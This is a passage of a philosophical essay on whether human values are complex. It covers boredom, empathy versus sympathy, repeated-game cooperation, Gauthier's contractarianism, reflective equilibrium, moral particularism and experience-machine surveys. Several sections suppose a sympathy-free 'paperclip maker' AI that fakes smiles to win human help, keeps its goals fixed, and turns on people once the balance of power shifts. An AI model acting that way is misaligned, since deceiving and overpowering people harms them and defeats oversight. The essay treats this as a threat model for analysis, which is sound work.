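For a limited agent, a desire for novelty can be more useful than such a procedure, as it was for the simulated bird that Singh and colleagues studied. But the researchers selected the bird's reward, so the bird did not reason its way to wanting novelty. A participant in a later discussion suggested that an engineer who cared only about a machine's abilities would give it a strong sense of boredom at first and let this fade as it learned better strategies. Yudkowsky wonders whether something similar happens to people, who may tolerate repetition better in old age because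 they have less time to benefit from a new discovery. If so, human boredom depends partly on how useful exploring is, though that would not make it merely a means.

Another critic argued that no agent will ever run out of interesting problems, because mathematicians have proved that some classes of problem have no general method of solution. A paperclip maker might face such problems for as long as it existed, but it would have a reason to work on them only if the answers led to more paperclips. Experience with games also suggests that play can become less varied as it approaches perfection. In 2022 players found a way to finish *Elden Ring*, a video game designed to occupy experts for many hours, in under seven minutes, mostly by running through a few doors and twitching on the spot. Nobody knows whether making paperclips would also become less varied as an agent got better at it.

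A different objection is that Yudkowsky has described his own tastes rather than everybody's. Some people go bowling every week for decades, and others play the same racing game thousands of times. Yudkowsky replied that even people with settled habits don't watch the same film every time they go to the cinema. Another reader thought that devoted players notice finer details and so find novelty where others see repetition. People clearly differ in how much sameness they can stand and in what they count as the same. These differences weaken Yudkowsky's account of what people want, but they don't support the idea that reasoning about means would produce boredom. They also make boredom longer to describe, because a full description would have to include them.

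### Predicting a feeling and sharing it

Some people expect a highly intelligent mind to care about others because it would understand their pain so well. In *Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, part of the online companion to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares list this among the arguments they have often encountered. Yudkowsky's earlier reply depends on distinguishing two abilities that usually go together in humans.

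*Sympathetic Minds* (2009) uses "empathy" to mean predicting other people by using one's own brain as a model. A brain is too complicated to work out from scratch, but people's brains are similar, so someone who wants to know how a friend will take bad news can imagine receiving it. "Sympathy" means sharing the feeling as well. The friend's distress hurts and the friend's relief is pleasant, which gives the person a reason to help.

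Yudkowsky suggests that sympathy may have begun between parents and children or between siblings. When humans were evolving, what relatives wanted was usually related to their reproductive success, so a parent who winced when a child winced would help the child in many situations. In his account, sympathy then spread to allies. Vampire bats share blood with other bats that have shared with them, and a specific urge to bring food is enough for that. A person who is pleased whenever a friend is pleased will do many more kinds of favour and can expect more in return.

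Yudkowsky argues that selection led people to share their relatives' feelings, rather than simply to want relatives to get what they want, because the simpler-sounding desire would need a definition of wanting. In his account, brains that predicted others by imitating them already had most of the machinery for sharing feelings. He links this machinery to mirror neurons, which are active both when an animal performs an action and when it watches another animal do the same. Neuroscientists dispute how much these cells contribute to understanding others, but the argument only requires that people use their own minds as models of other people's minds.

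A computer program would not need to do this. It could use a separate model of a person without letting the model's pain affect its own goals. A paperclip maker that depended on human help would study what made people cooperative, and it might display a smile when that was useful. Yudkowsky compares its attitude to that of a person operating a complicated machine, where some levers produce coins and others fire a bullet. Learning to operate the machine perfectly would give the person no reason to care about its welfare.

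The argument shows that an agent can predict pain without being moved by it. Sociopaths may be a human example, since one commenter on *Sympathetic Minds* suggested that they have empathy without sympathy. The argument does not show that every artificial mind will separate prediction from sympathy. Building a detailed enough model of another mind might change the mind that builds it, and a program trained on human behaviour might acquire something like human sympathy. But then the sympathy would come from how somebody built or trained the program, not from greater intelligence alone.

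### Cooperation without sympathy

Game theorists have worked out how far cooperation can go between players who care nothing for each other. In their standard case, the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players separately decide whether to cooperate. If both cooperate, each gets 3 points. If neither does, each gets 1. If only one cooperates, that player gets 0 and the other gets 5. Whatever the other player does, a player scores higher by refusing to cooperate, so two selfish players who meet once will get 1 point each.

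If they expect to meet again, each can threaten to stop cooperating for good after the first betrayal. Let $c$ be what a player gets in each round of mutual cooperation, $g$ what it gets by betraying a cooperative partner, and $d$ what it gets in each round after cooperation has broken down. Let $p$ be the probability, after each round, that there will be another. Cooperating throughout is worth $c/(1-p)$ on average, and betraying the partner now is worth $g + pd/(1-p)$. Cooperation is at least as good when

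$$p \geq \frac{g-c}{g-d}.$$

With the payoffs above, this is $(5-3)/(5-1) = 1/2$. Two players who don't care about each other can therefore keep cooperating if the chance of another round is at least 1/2.

More general results, known as folk theorems, cover many kinds of repeated games. They show that if the players care enough about the future, threats can sustain almost any arrangement that gives each player more than the others could limit them to. Some of these arrangements are very lopsided, so the theorems show how selfish agents could live by fair rules but give no reason to expect that they will.

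In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), the philosopher David Gauthier tried to derive fair dealing from self-interest. He argued that even people who don't care about one another's interests would be rational to become "constrained maximisers", who keep fair agreements with others of the same kind even when cheating would benefit them more. They gain because other constrained maximisers will deal with them. The argument depends on people being able to judge one another's characters better than chance.

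Imagine a population in which half the people are constrained maximisers and half are cheats, and any two of them meet once. Two constrained maximisers recognise each other 80 per cent of the time and then cooperate. A cheat fools a constrained maximiser 20 per cent of the time. In all other meetings nobody cooperates, and each gets 1. The average payoffs are

$$\text{constrained: } 1 + 0.5 \times 0.8 \times 2 - 0.5 \times 0.2 \times 1 = 1.7,$$

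$$\text{cheats: } 1 + 0.5 \times 0.2 \times 4 = 1.4.$$

Honesty is the better strategy here. If people are worse judges, so that recognition succeeds only 60 per cent of the time and cheats get away with it 40 per cent of the time, the constrained maximisers average 1.4 and the cheats 1.8. Gauthier's argument therefore favours honesty among people who can judge each other's intentions fairly well, but it gives an agent that is very good at hiding its intentions much less reason to be honest.

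In the comments on *Sympathetic Minds*, Yudkowsky wrote that even minds without sympathy, such as paperclip makers, might cooperate in a single Prisoner's Dilemma with a partner they believed could predict their decision, though they wouldn't like each other.

### When the game ends or one side is stronger

If two selfish players know that they will play exactly 100 rounds, neither has a reason to cooperate in the last one, because nobody can punish a betrayal afterwards. Since round 99 then can't affect round 100, they have no reason to cooperate in round 99 either, and the same reasoning goes back to the first round. But in 1982 the economists David Kreps, Paul Milgrom, John Roberts and Robert Wilson showed that selfish players may cooperate for most of a long game if each thinks there is a small chance that the other always returns cooperation. They still have a reason to stop near the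 end. The repeated game therefore doesn't explain why someone visits a dying friend, expecting no return visits, unless the visitor is thinking of what others will say.

A large difference in power does more damage to the derivation. Suppose that one player is so strong that, after robbing the other, it can get 4 in every later round without help. In the formula above, $d$ is now 4 for the strong player, and the condition for cooperation becomes

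$$p \geq \frac{5-3}{5-4} = 2.$$

Since no probability is greater than 1, even an endless future would not make cooperation worthwhile.

Hume had already imagined such a case, in which rational creatures live among human beings but are too weak to make anyone feel the effects of their resentment. He thought that people should treat these creatures gently out of humanity, but that the rules of justice would not apply to them. Gauthier accepted a similar limit, and wrote that animals, the unborn and people born with severe disabilities fall outside a morality based on mutual benefit. But he added that nobody may improve their bargaining position by making others worse off than they would have been without the interaction. This rule would protect the weak, but a party strong enough to take what it wants has no obvious self-interested reason to accept it.

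A selfish agent can have reasons for restraint other than fear of punishment. *What would power seeking misaligned AGI actually do* points out that mutualism, a relationship that benefits every species involved, often occurs between species that pose no threat to each other. The economist Mancur Olson argued that even a bandit who settles down to rule will leave his subjects part of what they produce, because people who can keep nothing have little reason to work.

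Suppose that a country produces 100 when the ruler takes nothing, and that production falls by 1 for every percentage point he takes. He gets the most by taking half, which reduces output to 50 and leaves 25 for him and 25 for his subjects. But if he could earn 30 by expelling them and working the land with machines, he would have no selfish reason to let them stay, so their safety depends on their being worth more to him than whatever could replace them.

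The same issue divided readers of *Sympathetic Minds*. One thought that a paperclip maker unable to overpower humanity would be as useful a trading partner as a human. Another replied that it would always be waiting for its chance and would turn on people as soon as they made a mistake. These views are compatible, because trade could benefit both sides while the balance of power lasted but would break down once it changed.

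### Whether intelligence leads to benevolence

Fox and Shulman (2010), in *Superintelligence does not imply benevolence*, consider three ways greater intelligence might make an agent kinder. The agent might find kindness useful, acquire a lasting disposition to be kind, or come to value human welfare for its own sake. They conclude that each is either insufficient or unlikely in a highly intelligent machine unless its designers take care to bring it about.

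Usefulness alone doesn't give an agent a lasting reason to care for others, because it depends on their being able to reward or punish the agent. A lasting disposition goes further, as with Bostrom's agent whose final goal is to keep its commitments, which would keep its word even after it became powerful. But an agent has a reason to adopt that goal only while it needs other agents' trust, and only if they can check that the change is real. It would also be bound only by what it had promised, so it might honour a treaty with its neighbours and still feel nothing when a flood destroyed their homes.

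Coming to value others for their own sake would remove these limits. LessWrong's *Benevolence*, an encyclopedia entry edited by Fox, grants that people sometimes make this change, which it describes as a moral shift discussed by Kant. Someone who starts helping others for the sake of reputation may end up caring about them. But according to the entry, a powerful AI is unlikely to make such a shift deliberately, because it has the usual reason to keep its goals unchanged. Gauthier also hoped that people who began cooperating from self-interest would grow attached to cooperation. This is quite plausible for people, but they already have sympathy, and Mill's example of the miser suggests that they can become attached to almost anything.

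The transhumanist writer Cannon (2010), in *Can non-benevolent super-intelligence persist?*, agrees with Fox that nobody should rely on kindness appearing by itself, but questions several of his arguments. Fox had used people's treatment of horses to show that being useful gives only limited protection. Cannon answers that the growing influence of the animal rights movement may be evidence against this. The movement shows that powerful agents sometimes restrain themselves for the benefit of weaker ones. But horses have gained no new power to punish anyone, so their usefulness and strength can hardly explain this restraint. Campaigners more often appeal to animals' suffering, which persuades people who already dislike suffering.

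Cannon also asks whether an agent could win at chess or make money if it destroyed the conditions those goals depend on. If it could not, a sensible agent would preserve those conditions. That is a good reason to keep a chessboard and an opponent, and perhaps a market, but not to make the opponent or the traders happy. Cannon adds that minds and existing programs already have competing goals whose influence shifts with circumstances, so a highly intelligent agent's goals might shift too. They might, but he gives no reason to expect them to shift towards kindness rather than away from it.

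Selfish agents with roughly equal power have good reasons to deal fairly with each other, so anyone who needs only that from them may not have to write fairness into the agents' goals. But self-interest is a poor substitute for sympathy toward those who have nothing to offer, such as animals or the dying.

In *Sympathetic Minds*, Yudkowsky allows that a significant fraction of evolved alien species could still have sympathy, since something that evolved once could evolve again. On his account, they would have it because their ancestors cared for relatives and traded favours, and because their brains predicted others by imitation. A description of human values that left out sympathy would have to include these facts for a reader to infer it.

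## Whether reflection would leave a short rule

Even if sympathy and boredom come from our evolutionary history, people might decide on reflection that they could do without them. This possibility led Wei Dai to ask in 2011 whether human values are complex. He accepted that natural selection may explain why people have so many motives. But he took a person's actual values to be the ones they would endorse in reflective equilibrium, and he saw no reason why those had to be complex as well. Much of what looks like a long list of values might be mere behaviour that people would discard after enough thought.

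### Behaviour that people would disown

Wei Dai was responding to a series of posts by the blogger Scott Alexander. One of them, *Tendencies in reflective equilibrium* (2011), describes a man called Bob who thinks ten years in prison is fair for a homeless man who steals $1,000. Later, having forgotten this answer, Bob gives five years to a hedge fund manager who steals $1,000,000. An equation could reproduce Bob's answers, with terms for the thief's wealth, the amount stolen, how recently Bob has eaten and whether his local team has been winning. This equation would horrify Bob. If he saw his two answers side by side, he would probably admit to prejudice and choose new sentences that punished the larger theft more.

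The rule Bob would endorse is shorter than the equation that predicts him, because it has no terms for lunch or sport. How much shorter is less clear, because reflection can add terms as well as remove them. One reader suggested that people imagine the homeless man pointing a gun at a cashier and the manager sitting at a spreadsheet. If Bob decides on reflection that armed robbery is worse than fraud, his rule needs a term for violence, and perhaps others for threats and for victims who cannot afford the loss.

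One defender of complex values asked Wei Dai whether he would really discard boredom, sympathy for other people, or the wish not to have an outside agent optimise his life too hard. Dai thought he might. He sometimes wished he got bored less easily. He disliked the idea of people enjoying the same thing for ever because he had an aversion to things that are too easy. That aversion probably came from a wish to show others that he liked a challenge, which seemed a poor basis for a value. The longer he thought about sympathy, the less clear it was why he might want to keep that either.

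He added that "keep" and "discard" were the wrong words. In his view, people start with feelings and habits and have to construct their values from them, so each proposed value needs a reason for including it. Hume's man who exercises for his health can give no reason for hating pain, so the hatred of pain would fail this test along with boredom. Applied evenly, the test leaves a person with no values. To end up with a few, Wei Dai would have to exempt some values from the test and explain why boredom and sympathy don't qualify for exemption.

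### Values that resist removal

Another participant thought that a good deal of complexity would survive reflection because many values lead the people who hold them to reject changes to those values. A mother who considers a change that would end her love for her children will judge it by her current values and refuse it. The same goes for someone who wants varied experiences. An objector replied that many beliefs also lead people to reject challenges to them, and nobody thinks that is a good reason to hold those beliefs. A conspiracy theorist, for instance, can treat every piece of contrary evidence as part of the plot.

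The objector's comparison works only if values can be mistaken in the way that beliefs can. The conspiracy theorist is wrong because there was no plot, whatever he thinks. Unless there is a moral truth, the mother has no similar fact to be wrong about. But the self-defence argument applies equally to simple values. A person who wanted only pleasure would refuse to acquire a love of variety that might get in its way. The argument gives a reason to expect people to keep the many values they already endorse, but little reason to expect them to keep the values they are unsure about, which are the ones Wei Dai expected to lose.

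The same participant had already pointed out that even utilitarian theories have to settle many independent questions, such as how to count minds and how to compare infinite worlds. Wei Dai replied that this would make human values complex only because all values are, and wouldn't show that they are much more complex than those of an agent that maximises pleasure. The participant answered that a love of variety is not much more arbitrary than any version of hedonism precise enough to settle those questions, so probably either both would survive reflection or neither would.

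A later contributor questioned whether reflection removes values at all. A writer may approve of working on a novel more than of reading funny websites, and may wish the websites took up less of the day, but there is nothing wrong with reading them once the day's writing is done. On this view, reflection mostly ranks a person's wants, so a description of the result has to include both the wants and the ranking. This seems right about ordinary pleasures, but it describes Bob's prejudice poorly, because he would not want to indulge it even in his free time.

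The defender who had asked about boredom also gave the example of a machine that makes a cheeseburger on request. It must not burn down the world or kill the neighbour's dog for meat, so it seems to need a great deal of information about what people want. Wei Dai suggested giving it a goal that penalises letting anything consequential, except a cheeseburger, cross a boundary around the machine. He also thought that describing what he really wanted might take less information than describing how to do one job while leaving the rest of the world unchanged. The boundary is ingenious, but heat, smells and radio signals would cross it all the time, and somebody would have to specify which of them count as consequential. His more general point is good, because a person could have simple values and still find it laborious to describe how to do an errand safely.

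### Where reflection ends

The same defender said that if reflection includes changing one's own mind without restriction, he would begin by strengthening his safeguards against simpler values, while Wei Dai would begin by weakening his own. They could end up with very different values, and a stupid person would "just end up someplace stupid". The defender concluded that reflective equilibrium, understood this way, was almost useless.

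Wei Dai agreed that people might diverge, and thought that thinking alone could cause this because they start with different intuitions, including about how to settle conflicts between intuitions. But he found the idea useful for showing that the evolutionary argument doesn't establish what anybody's actual values are like. Yudkowsky had meant the argument to apply to everyone, so that a person who believed their own values were simple would be objectively wrong. Wei Dai said that if reflection can lead people to different values, defenders of complexity may only be able to say that such a person's plans would be bad by the defenders' own values.

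People use "reflective equilibrium" in two ways. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* describes the method that the philosopher John Rawls proposed, in which a new case can upset the fit between principles and judgements. Yudkowsky and many of his readers mean a final state, which a person would reach after considering every relevant argument. A short rule might therefore count as an equilibrium in Rawls's sense and still need an exception when a new case comes up.

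What does reaching a final state imply about length? Let $s$ be a full description of a person before reflection, $p$ the procedure they follow, and $e$ the arguments and experiences they meet on the way. Their final values $v$ follow from these three, so, apart from a small overhead for joining the programs together,

$$K(v) \le K(s) + K(p) + K(e).$$

This sets a maximum length for $v$ but no minimum. If the procedure ends by deleting everything except the desire for pleasure, $v$ will be about as short as hedonism, no matter how complicated the person was at the start.

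If people still disagreed after reflection, some of their values would need a rule of at least a certain length, but that minimum is tiny. If all eight billion people on Earth reflected and no two ended up with the same values, at least 3.7 billion of them would have values that needed a program of 32 binary digits or more, because there are only about 4.3 billion shorter programs. Thirty-two digits is four bytes, enough to store a four-letter word. Agreement would be no more informative about length, because everybody might converge on the same thousand pages.

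One participant asked why the eventual answer mattered, since people who don't yet know it can only give a machine their present, complicated uncertainty. Wei Dai replied that it affects which projects are worth attempting, because if the answer could be simple, somebody might find it within a few decades and write it directly into an AI system.

### How much simplicity should count

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes much of ethics as fitting a curve to intuitions. Intuitions about particular cases are like points on a graph, and a moral principle is like a line drawn through them. Ethicists differ in how far they let the line stray from the points to keep it simple.

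An example shows how much can depend on that trade-off. Suppose a person has made 100,000 yes-or-no judgements and the reader of the description already knows the cases, so recording each judgement takes one bit. Three possible accounts of this person's values follow.

| Account | Length in binary digits | Judgements contradicted |
|---|---|---|
| One-line rule | 400 | 10,000 |
| One-page rule | 20,000 | 1,000 |
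| List of every judgement | 100,000 | 0 |

Let $\ell$ be the length of an account, $n$ the number of judgements it contradicts, and $w$ the number of extra digits the person would accept to avoid contradicting one more. The best account is the one with the lowest value of

$$\ell + wn.$$

If $w$ is below about 2.2, the one-line rule is the best choice. Between 2.2 and 80 the page is best, and above 80 the person should keep the list instead of a rule. The judgements are the same in all three cases, so someone who feels strongly that values ought to be simple can reach a one-line rule without a fitting mistake, while a neighbour with the same judgements ends up with a page.

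The theory of description length gives a way to choose $w$ when the aim is to store the judgements exactly. The one-line rule then needs roughly another 47,000 digits to list its exceptions, while the page needs only about 8,000 more to list its own. The page and its exceptions come to 28,000 digits, the shortest total of the three. But this calculation assumes that every judgement is worth preserving, and somebody who regards the exceptions as errors, as Bob regards his prejudice, has no reason to store them.

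Scientists have good reason to prefer a simple curve, because measurements contain errors and a curve that bends to pass through every point fits the errors too. Moral philosophers who believe in an objective moral truth can say the same about intuitions. Carlsmith asks what happens if there is no such truth for the curve to map. He imagines a person who refuses to draw a curve and does whatever seems right in each case. Calling this policy over-fitted, he points out, assumes there is something to predict.

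A participant in the 2011 discussion had made the same objection to Wei Dai. The participant said that the usual arguments for Occam's razor apply to facts and not to values, and that an intuition that values should be simple might not survive a clear understanding of this, or of how human psychology can make complicated things seem simple. This is the best of the replies, but a person could still just want to have simple values, as others want a tidy house. Carlsmith doubts that such a preference could matter much, since it would have to compete with what people feel about suffering, death and joy. It could settle cases that a person hardly cares about, but it seems far too weak to justify discarding sympathy.

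Refusing to draw curves also causes problems. People may have no intuition about a new kind of case, and slaveholders could have defended themselves by appealing to what seemed right to them. Nobody can give everyone equal consideration and also be especially helpful to friends, whatever their preferences. But the need for consistency is less of a reason to favour short rules than it might seem, because, as a reader of Alexander's post observed, people can make almost any set of preferences consistent by adding enough terms to the formula.

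Some conflicts are harder to resolve. Carlsmith compares a small, very happy world with a second in which all the same people are better off and some extra creatures have lives barely worth living. The second seems better. A third world, with as many creatures as the second but with happiness spread equally and slightly higher on average, seems better still. With large enough numbers, though, the third world could consist entirely of barely happy lizards, and most people would prefer the first world to that, which makes their preferences circular.

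Decision theorists warn that someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A might pay to swap one option for another until they were back where they started, with less money. Carlsmith agrees that this would be foolish but argues that breaking the circle also involves a loss. Each of the three preferences was real, so removing one means overriding something the person cares about. Any of the three could be overridden, so someone with twenty separate circles of this kind could become any of $3^{20}$, or nearly 3.5 billion, coherent agents, and coherence alone doesn't determine which.

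### Judgement without principles

Moral particularists think that rules, short or long, are the wrong thing to look for. The British philosopher Jonathan Dancy, quoted in *Jonathan Dancy's Particularism* (Paya 2008), saw ethics as progressing from monism, which has one moral principle, through pluralism, which has many, to particularism, which has none. Ross's pluralism would then be a halfway stage. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism*, the main motive for particularism is that principles commonly have exceptions, and the exceptions often have exceptions too.

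Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith, who reject particularism, give an example in *Ethical Particularism and Patterns* (2000). We hear that somebody broke a promise and think it was wrong. Then we learn that breaking it was necessary to save a life, and we change our minds. Later we find out that many more people died as a result, and we again think it was wrong.

Dancy's main argument is that a consideration may count in favour of an action in one case and against it in another. The fact that a remark is funny is usually a reason to make it. At a funeral, it may be a reason to keep quiet, or a stronger reason than usual to speak because the mood has become unbearably solemn. If every reason can count for or against an action depending on the case, it seems hopeless to look for a principle on which being funny, or keeping a promise, always counts in favour.

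Many opponents accept the examples but reject the conclusion, because the changes in how a feature counts might themselves follow rules. Suppose that 20 yes-or-no features of a situation can matter morally, and that each can cancel, strengthen, reverse or leave unchanged any of the others. Two binary digits can record the effect in each of the $20 \times 19 = 380$ ordered pairs, so recording all the interactions takes 760 digits. At the other extreme, each of the $2^{20} = 1{,}048{,}576$ combinations of features might have its own verdict, and the full table would take over a million digits. The example of the funny remark is consistent with both possibilities. Dancy objects that if reasons behave as he describes, any principles that happened to hold would be "cosmic accidents". But the pairwise rules might hold for a good reason, such as the effect of jokes on mourners.

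The philosopher John McDowell argued in *Virtue and Reason* (1979) that a person knows what to do by being someone who sees situations in a distinctive way, rather than by applying universal principles. The course handout *Virtue and reason III* (2019) explains how he uses hard cases to support this. When an argument about a difficult choice runs out, people may be left saying "You just don't see it." If moral knowledge were a set of principles, the difficulty would mean only that people were not clever enough to apply them. McDowell thinks that does not fully explain the difficulty of some cases. But grammar has rules, and people can still see at once that a sentence is ungrammatical and get stuck on odd ones.

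McDowell also relies on Ludwig Wittgenstein's argument that stating a rule never settles by itself how to apply it to the next case. A pupil told to "add 2" could always interpret the instruction in some unexpected way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) notes that this argument would make particularism true wherever people use concepts. It would apply even to arithmetic, where a one-line program can print the even numbers. Kolmogorov complexity is defined relative to a machine that interprets programs in a fixed way, so the problem of how people interpret a rule has no bearing on the rule's length.

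Particularists disagree about how much to claim. Dancy's more cautious version, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism*, allows that there may be some moral principles but holds that good moral thinking does not depend on them. If so, a short description of values could still exist, even if no wise person ever used it. Richard Holton's version is more relevant to length, because it holds that a principle explains each moral truth but no finite set of principles explains them all. Even if he is right, a short program might still produce all the principles. One standard theory of arithmetic has infinitely many axioms, and no finite number of them can prove the rest, but a short program can list them all because they follow a few patterns. Every program would fail to produce Holton's principles only if they followed no pattern that a program could capture.

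Nearly all philosophers on both sides agree that two situations cannot differ morally unless they also differ in some other way. There is therefore a function that takes a complete description of any situation and gives the moral verdict. But both sides usually deny that this function is a principle, because it may be just an enormous table full of irrelevant detail. The table would be infinite if the range of situations were infinite.

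### Learning from a finite number of cases

Jackson, Pettit and Smith argue that right actions must share a pattern that people could in principle describe without using moral words. Children learn what "right" and "wrong" mean from a limited number of examples. They then apply the words to new situations, and other people understand them and often agree. If the examples had nothing in common apart from the word, the children would have had nothing to learn.

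The table of 20 features shows why this is persuasive. A child who heard 20 moral verdicts a day for fifteen years would hear 109,500, which could cover at most about a tenth of the combinations of features. If every combination had an independent verdict, the child would have no better than even odds of guessing the verdict on any of the other 939,000. People do much better than that at predicting one another's moral reactions, so the verdicts they learn cannot be a table of unrelated entries.

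In *Can a Particularist Learn the Difference Between Right and Wrong?* (1999), Dancy took his critics to be assuming that the examples must be similar in ways that only a believer in principles can accept, and he argued that this does not follow. McDowell's work suggests one way to develop this reply. Someone who already understands courage may see plenty in common among courageous actions, even if an observer who can describe only bodily movements and their effects would find no common pattern. A child who grows up among people with a certain outlook learns to share it and can then see the resemblance.

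This may well be how moral education feels from the inside. But the child starts without the outlook and acquires it from what other people do and say, which an observer could record without moral words. The trained brain then responds to some situations with approval and to others with disapproval. A complete description of that brain would be finite, and the responses could be predicted from it. McDowell could accept this and still deny that the description would help anyone understand courage. He could also say that moral truth goes beyond what any brain has learned. Neither answer supports the claim that human moral judgement itself has no finite description.

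A finite pattern can still be very long. *The Cambridge Grammar of the English Language* (2002) has more than 1,800 pages and isn't presented as complete, yet five-year-olds speak English fluently. Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge, who also defend principles, argue that practical wisdom requires only a finite number of possible reasons and a finite number of conditions that affect them. They could be right even if a full list of these filled many volumes.

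The number of examples does limit how much a child can learn from them. Let $b$ be the child's brain at the start, $x$ the cases the child meets and $r$ the pattern of judgement the child ends up with. If the verdicts are the only other thing the child learns from, then

$$K(r \mid b, x) \le 109{,}500 + C,$$

where $C$ is the length of a short program that presents the cases and verdicts to a simulation of the brain. The verdicts would fill five or six pages. Children also hear reasons and stories, which raises the figure.

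But this limit applies only to a reader who already has the child's brain and experiences. Two children with very different brains could hear the same verdicts about the same cases and still judge new cases differently. Human children mostly don't, presumably because they find the same comparisons natural. For example, they notice who got hurt before they notice the colour of his shirt. A reader without those tendencies would also need a description of them, which could be up to 775 megabytes long under the limit set by the genome.

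## What people's choices and judgements show

If human values follow from a short rule, the rule should predict what people choose. The best-known candidate is hedonism, which says that people want only pleasant experiences for their own sake. Several philosophers have tested it with surveys. Economists and psychologists have also tried to measure how many things people value and how well a simple formula can predict their moral judgements.

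### The experience machine

The philosopher Robert Nozick described the test in *The Experience Machine*, a passage of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). A person floats in a tank with electrodes attached to the brain, and a machine provides any experience they like, such as writing a great novel or making a friend. While connected, they believe it is really happening. The machine is a third alternative in Yudkowsky's sense because it supplies the pleasure of friendship without an actual friend.

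Nozick thought people had good reasons to refuse the experience machine. They want to do certain things, not just have the experience of doing them. They also want to be a certain sort of person, and someone who has spent years in the machine's tank is neither kind nor unkind. If he is right, a refusal may express several terminal values rather than a single value called reality.

In *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, Weijers (2013) put Nozick's question to 79 first-year philosophy and marketing students. Sixty-six of them (84 per cent) preferred to live in reality, but their explanations make the figure harder to interpret. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine*, about a third of those who refused had disregarded some part of the story, as people do when they worry that the machine will break down. Some said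 they had responsibilities to other people, although Nozick had asked readers to assume that everyone else could plug in too. A student who refuses the machine for the sake of a younger brother wants something besides their own pleasure, but not necessarily contact with reality.

### Turning the choice around

In Nozick's story the real life is also the life the reader already has, so people might refuse the machine because they value reality or because they dislike giving up what they know. Psychologists call an irrational preference for leaving things as they are status quo bias. *Intuitive Biases in Judgments about Thought Experiments* (Weijers, 2013) illustrates it with students who received either a mug or a chocolate bar for filling in a survey and could then swap. Since chance decided who got which, about half should have preferred the other item, but only about 10 per cent swapped.

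Felipe De Brigard reversed Nozick's story to separate the two motives. He asked students to imagine that they had lived their whole lives in the machine and could now leave it. The Chronicle of Higher Education reports that 54 per cent chose reality when they knew nothing about their real life, 13 per cent when that life was in a maximum security prison, and 50 per cent when it was that of a multimillionaire artist in Monaco. The Monaco result is the most surprising, because half the students preferred a familiar simulated life to a luxurious real one.

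Weijers (2018) reports in *Experience Machine Experiments* that only 24 students answered each version, so the percentages represent 13, 3 and 12 people. With so few, chance alone could easily move a result near 50 per cent by 20 points in either direction. De Brigard also never asked his students Nozick's original question, so their answers have to be compared with those of students at another university.

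Suppose the results are reliable all the same. Let $r$ be the value a person places on living in reality, $h$ the extra pleasure the machine offers, and $s$ the person's attachment to the life they already have, all in the same units. Someone in reality refuses to plug in if $r + s > h$. Someone in the machine refuses to unplug if $h + s > r$. Both are true whenever

$$|r - h| < s.$$

A person with $r = 5$, $h = 6$ and $s = 2$ would stay wherever they were, though reality matters to them nearly as much as all the pleasure the machine could add. So would a person with $r = 0$, $h = 1$ and $s = 2$, who doesn't care about reality at all. Reversing the story can show that people are strongly attached to their present lives, but not that reality is worth nothing to them, so the experiment doesn't establish the claim in the title of De Brigard (2025), *Reality Doesn't Matter*. De Brigard adds that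 people's aversion to risk may also influence their answers, which is plausible.

The attachment is also not obviously a bias, since anyone who leaves the machine loses all the people they know. Weijers tested how much this matters to American online workers, and presented the results at a conference, not in a reviewed article. Of 140 people offered a permanent place in a machine, 58 per cent refused. Another 101 people read that their family and friends had all entered machines of their own and would be out of reach either way, and only 32 per cent refused. In both versions, the machine offered improved copies of their family and friends.

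Weijers's percentages count how many people refused, not how much any of them valued reality, so they don't show that losing existing relationships makes reality about half as valuable, as Weijers concluded. A hedonist could also explain the drop, since a world without one's family would be much less pleasant. But some participants probably wanted their actual friends rather than more entertaining copies. For them, part of $s$ is a terminal value, and a full description of that value would have to include who their friends are.

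### When both lives are equally happy

Weijers also tried to remove the influence of people's attachment to their present lives. In his earlier study, students advised a stranger who had unknowingly spent half his life in an experience machine and had enjoyed that half far more than the half he spent in reality. Of 77 students, 55 per cent thought the machine would be best for him. In Nozick's version, only 16 per cent had chosen it.

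With $s$ close to zero, the students were comparing $r$ with $h$, and they split almost evenly. This counts against the view that the machine easily refutes hedonism, but it doesn't support hedonism either, because by the hedonists' rule nearly everyone should have recommended the machine. The students who did recommend it may also have valued reality, but less than a large increase in pleasure.

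Rowland (2017) also set $h$ to zero in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*. He told 81 online participants that Boris would be equally happy in either life, and 73 of them chose reality. Seven of the other eight gave explanations suggesting that they had ticked the wrong box or thought the machine would be safer or more pleasant.

Rowland offered no option to say that the two lives were equally good. He replies that only one of the 73 wrote that it made no difference, and that indifferent people would have split about evenly between the two options. The second point is weak, because somebody who is 95 per cent sure that hedonism is true still has a reason to choose reality. That person loses nothing by it and might gain something of value. But most participants explained that reality matters in itself, which sounds more like a terminal value than a precaution against being wrong.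 As with Ross's pairs of equally pleasant worlds, the choice doesn't show how much reality matters.

Hindriks and Douven (2018) replaced Nozick's experience machine with a pill. In the figures given by the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 29 per cent of participants accepted a machine and 53 per cent accepted the pill. The pill changes how people feel but not what they perceive, so the 47 per cent who declined it must have had some reason other than staying in contact with the world. They may want their feelings to fit their circumstances, as a widow may not want to feel delighted at her husband's funeral. That would be a further terminal value, and answers to Nozick's question alone would not distinguish it from a wish for contact with reality.

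### Choosing and being happy

In *What Do You Think Would Make You Happier?*, Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues (2012) asked people which of two options they would choose and which they thought would make them happier. One scenario offered a job paying $80,000 a year that left time for 7.5 hours of sleep, or a job paying $140,000 with unusual hours. A person who expects to be happier in the first job but would take the second seems to want something besides happiness.

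*What Do You Think Would Make You Happier?* reports surveys of about 2,700 Americans, including patients in a Denver waiting room, a national telephone sample and students at Cornell University. Respondents said which of two options they would choose and which would make them happier, and the two answers matched about 83 per cent of the time. The paper found that the mismatches were systematic, so carelessness cannot explain them all. A sense of purpose, control over one's life, the happiness of one's family and social status all helped to predict choices even after the researchers controlled for predicted happiness.

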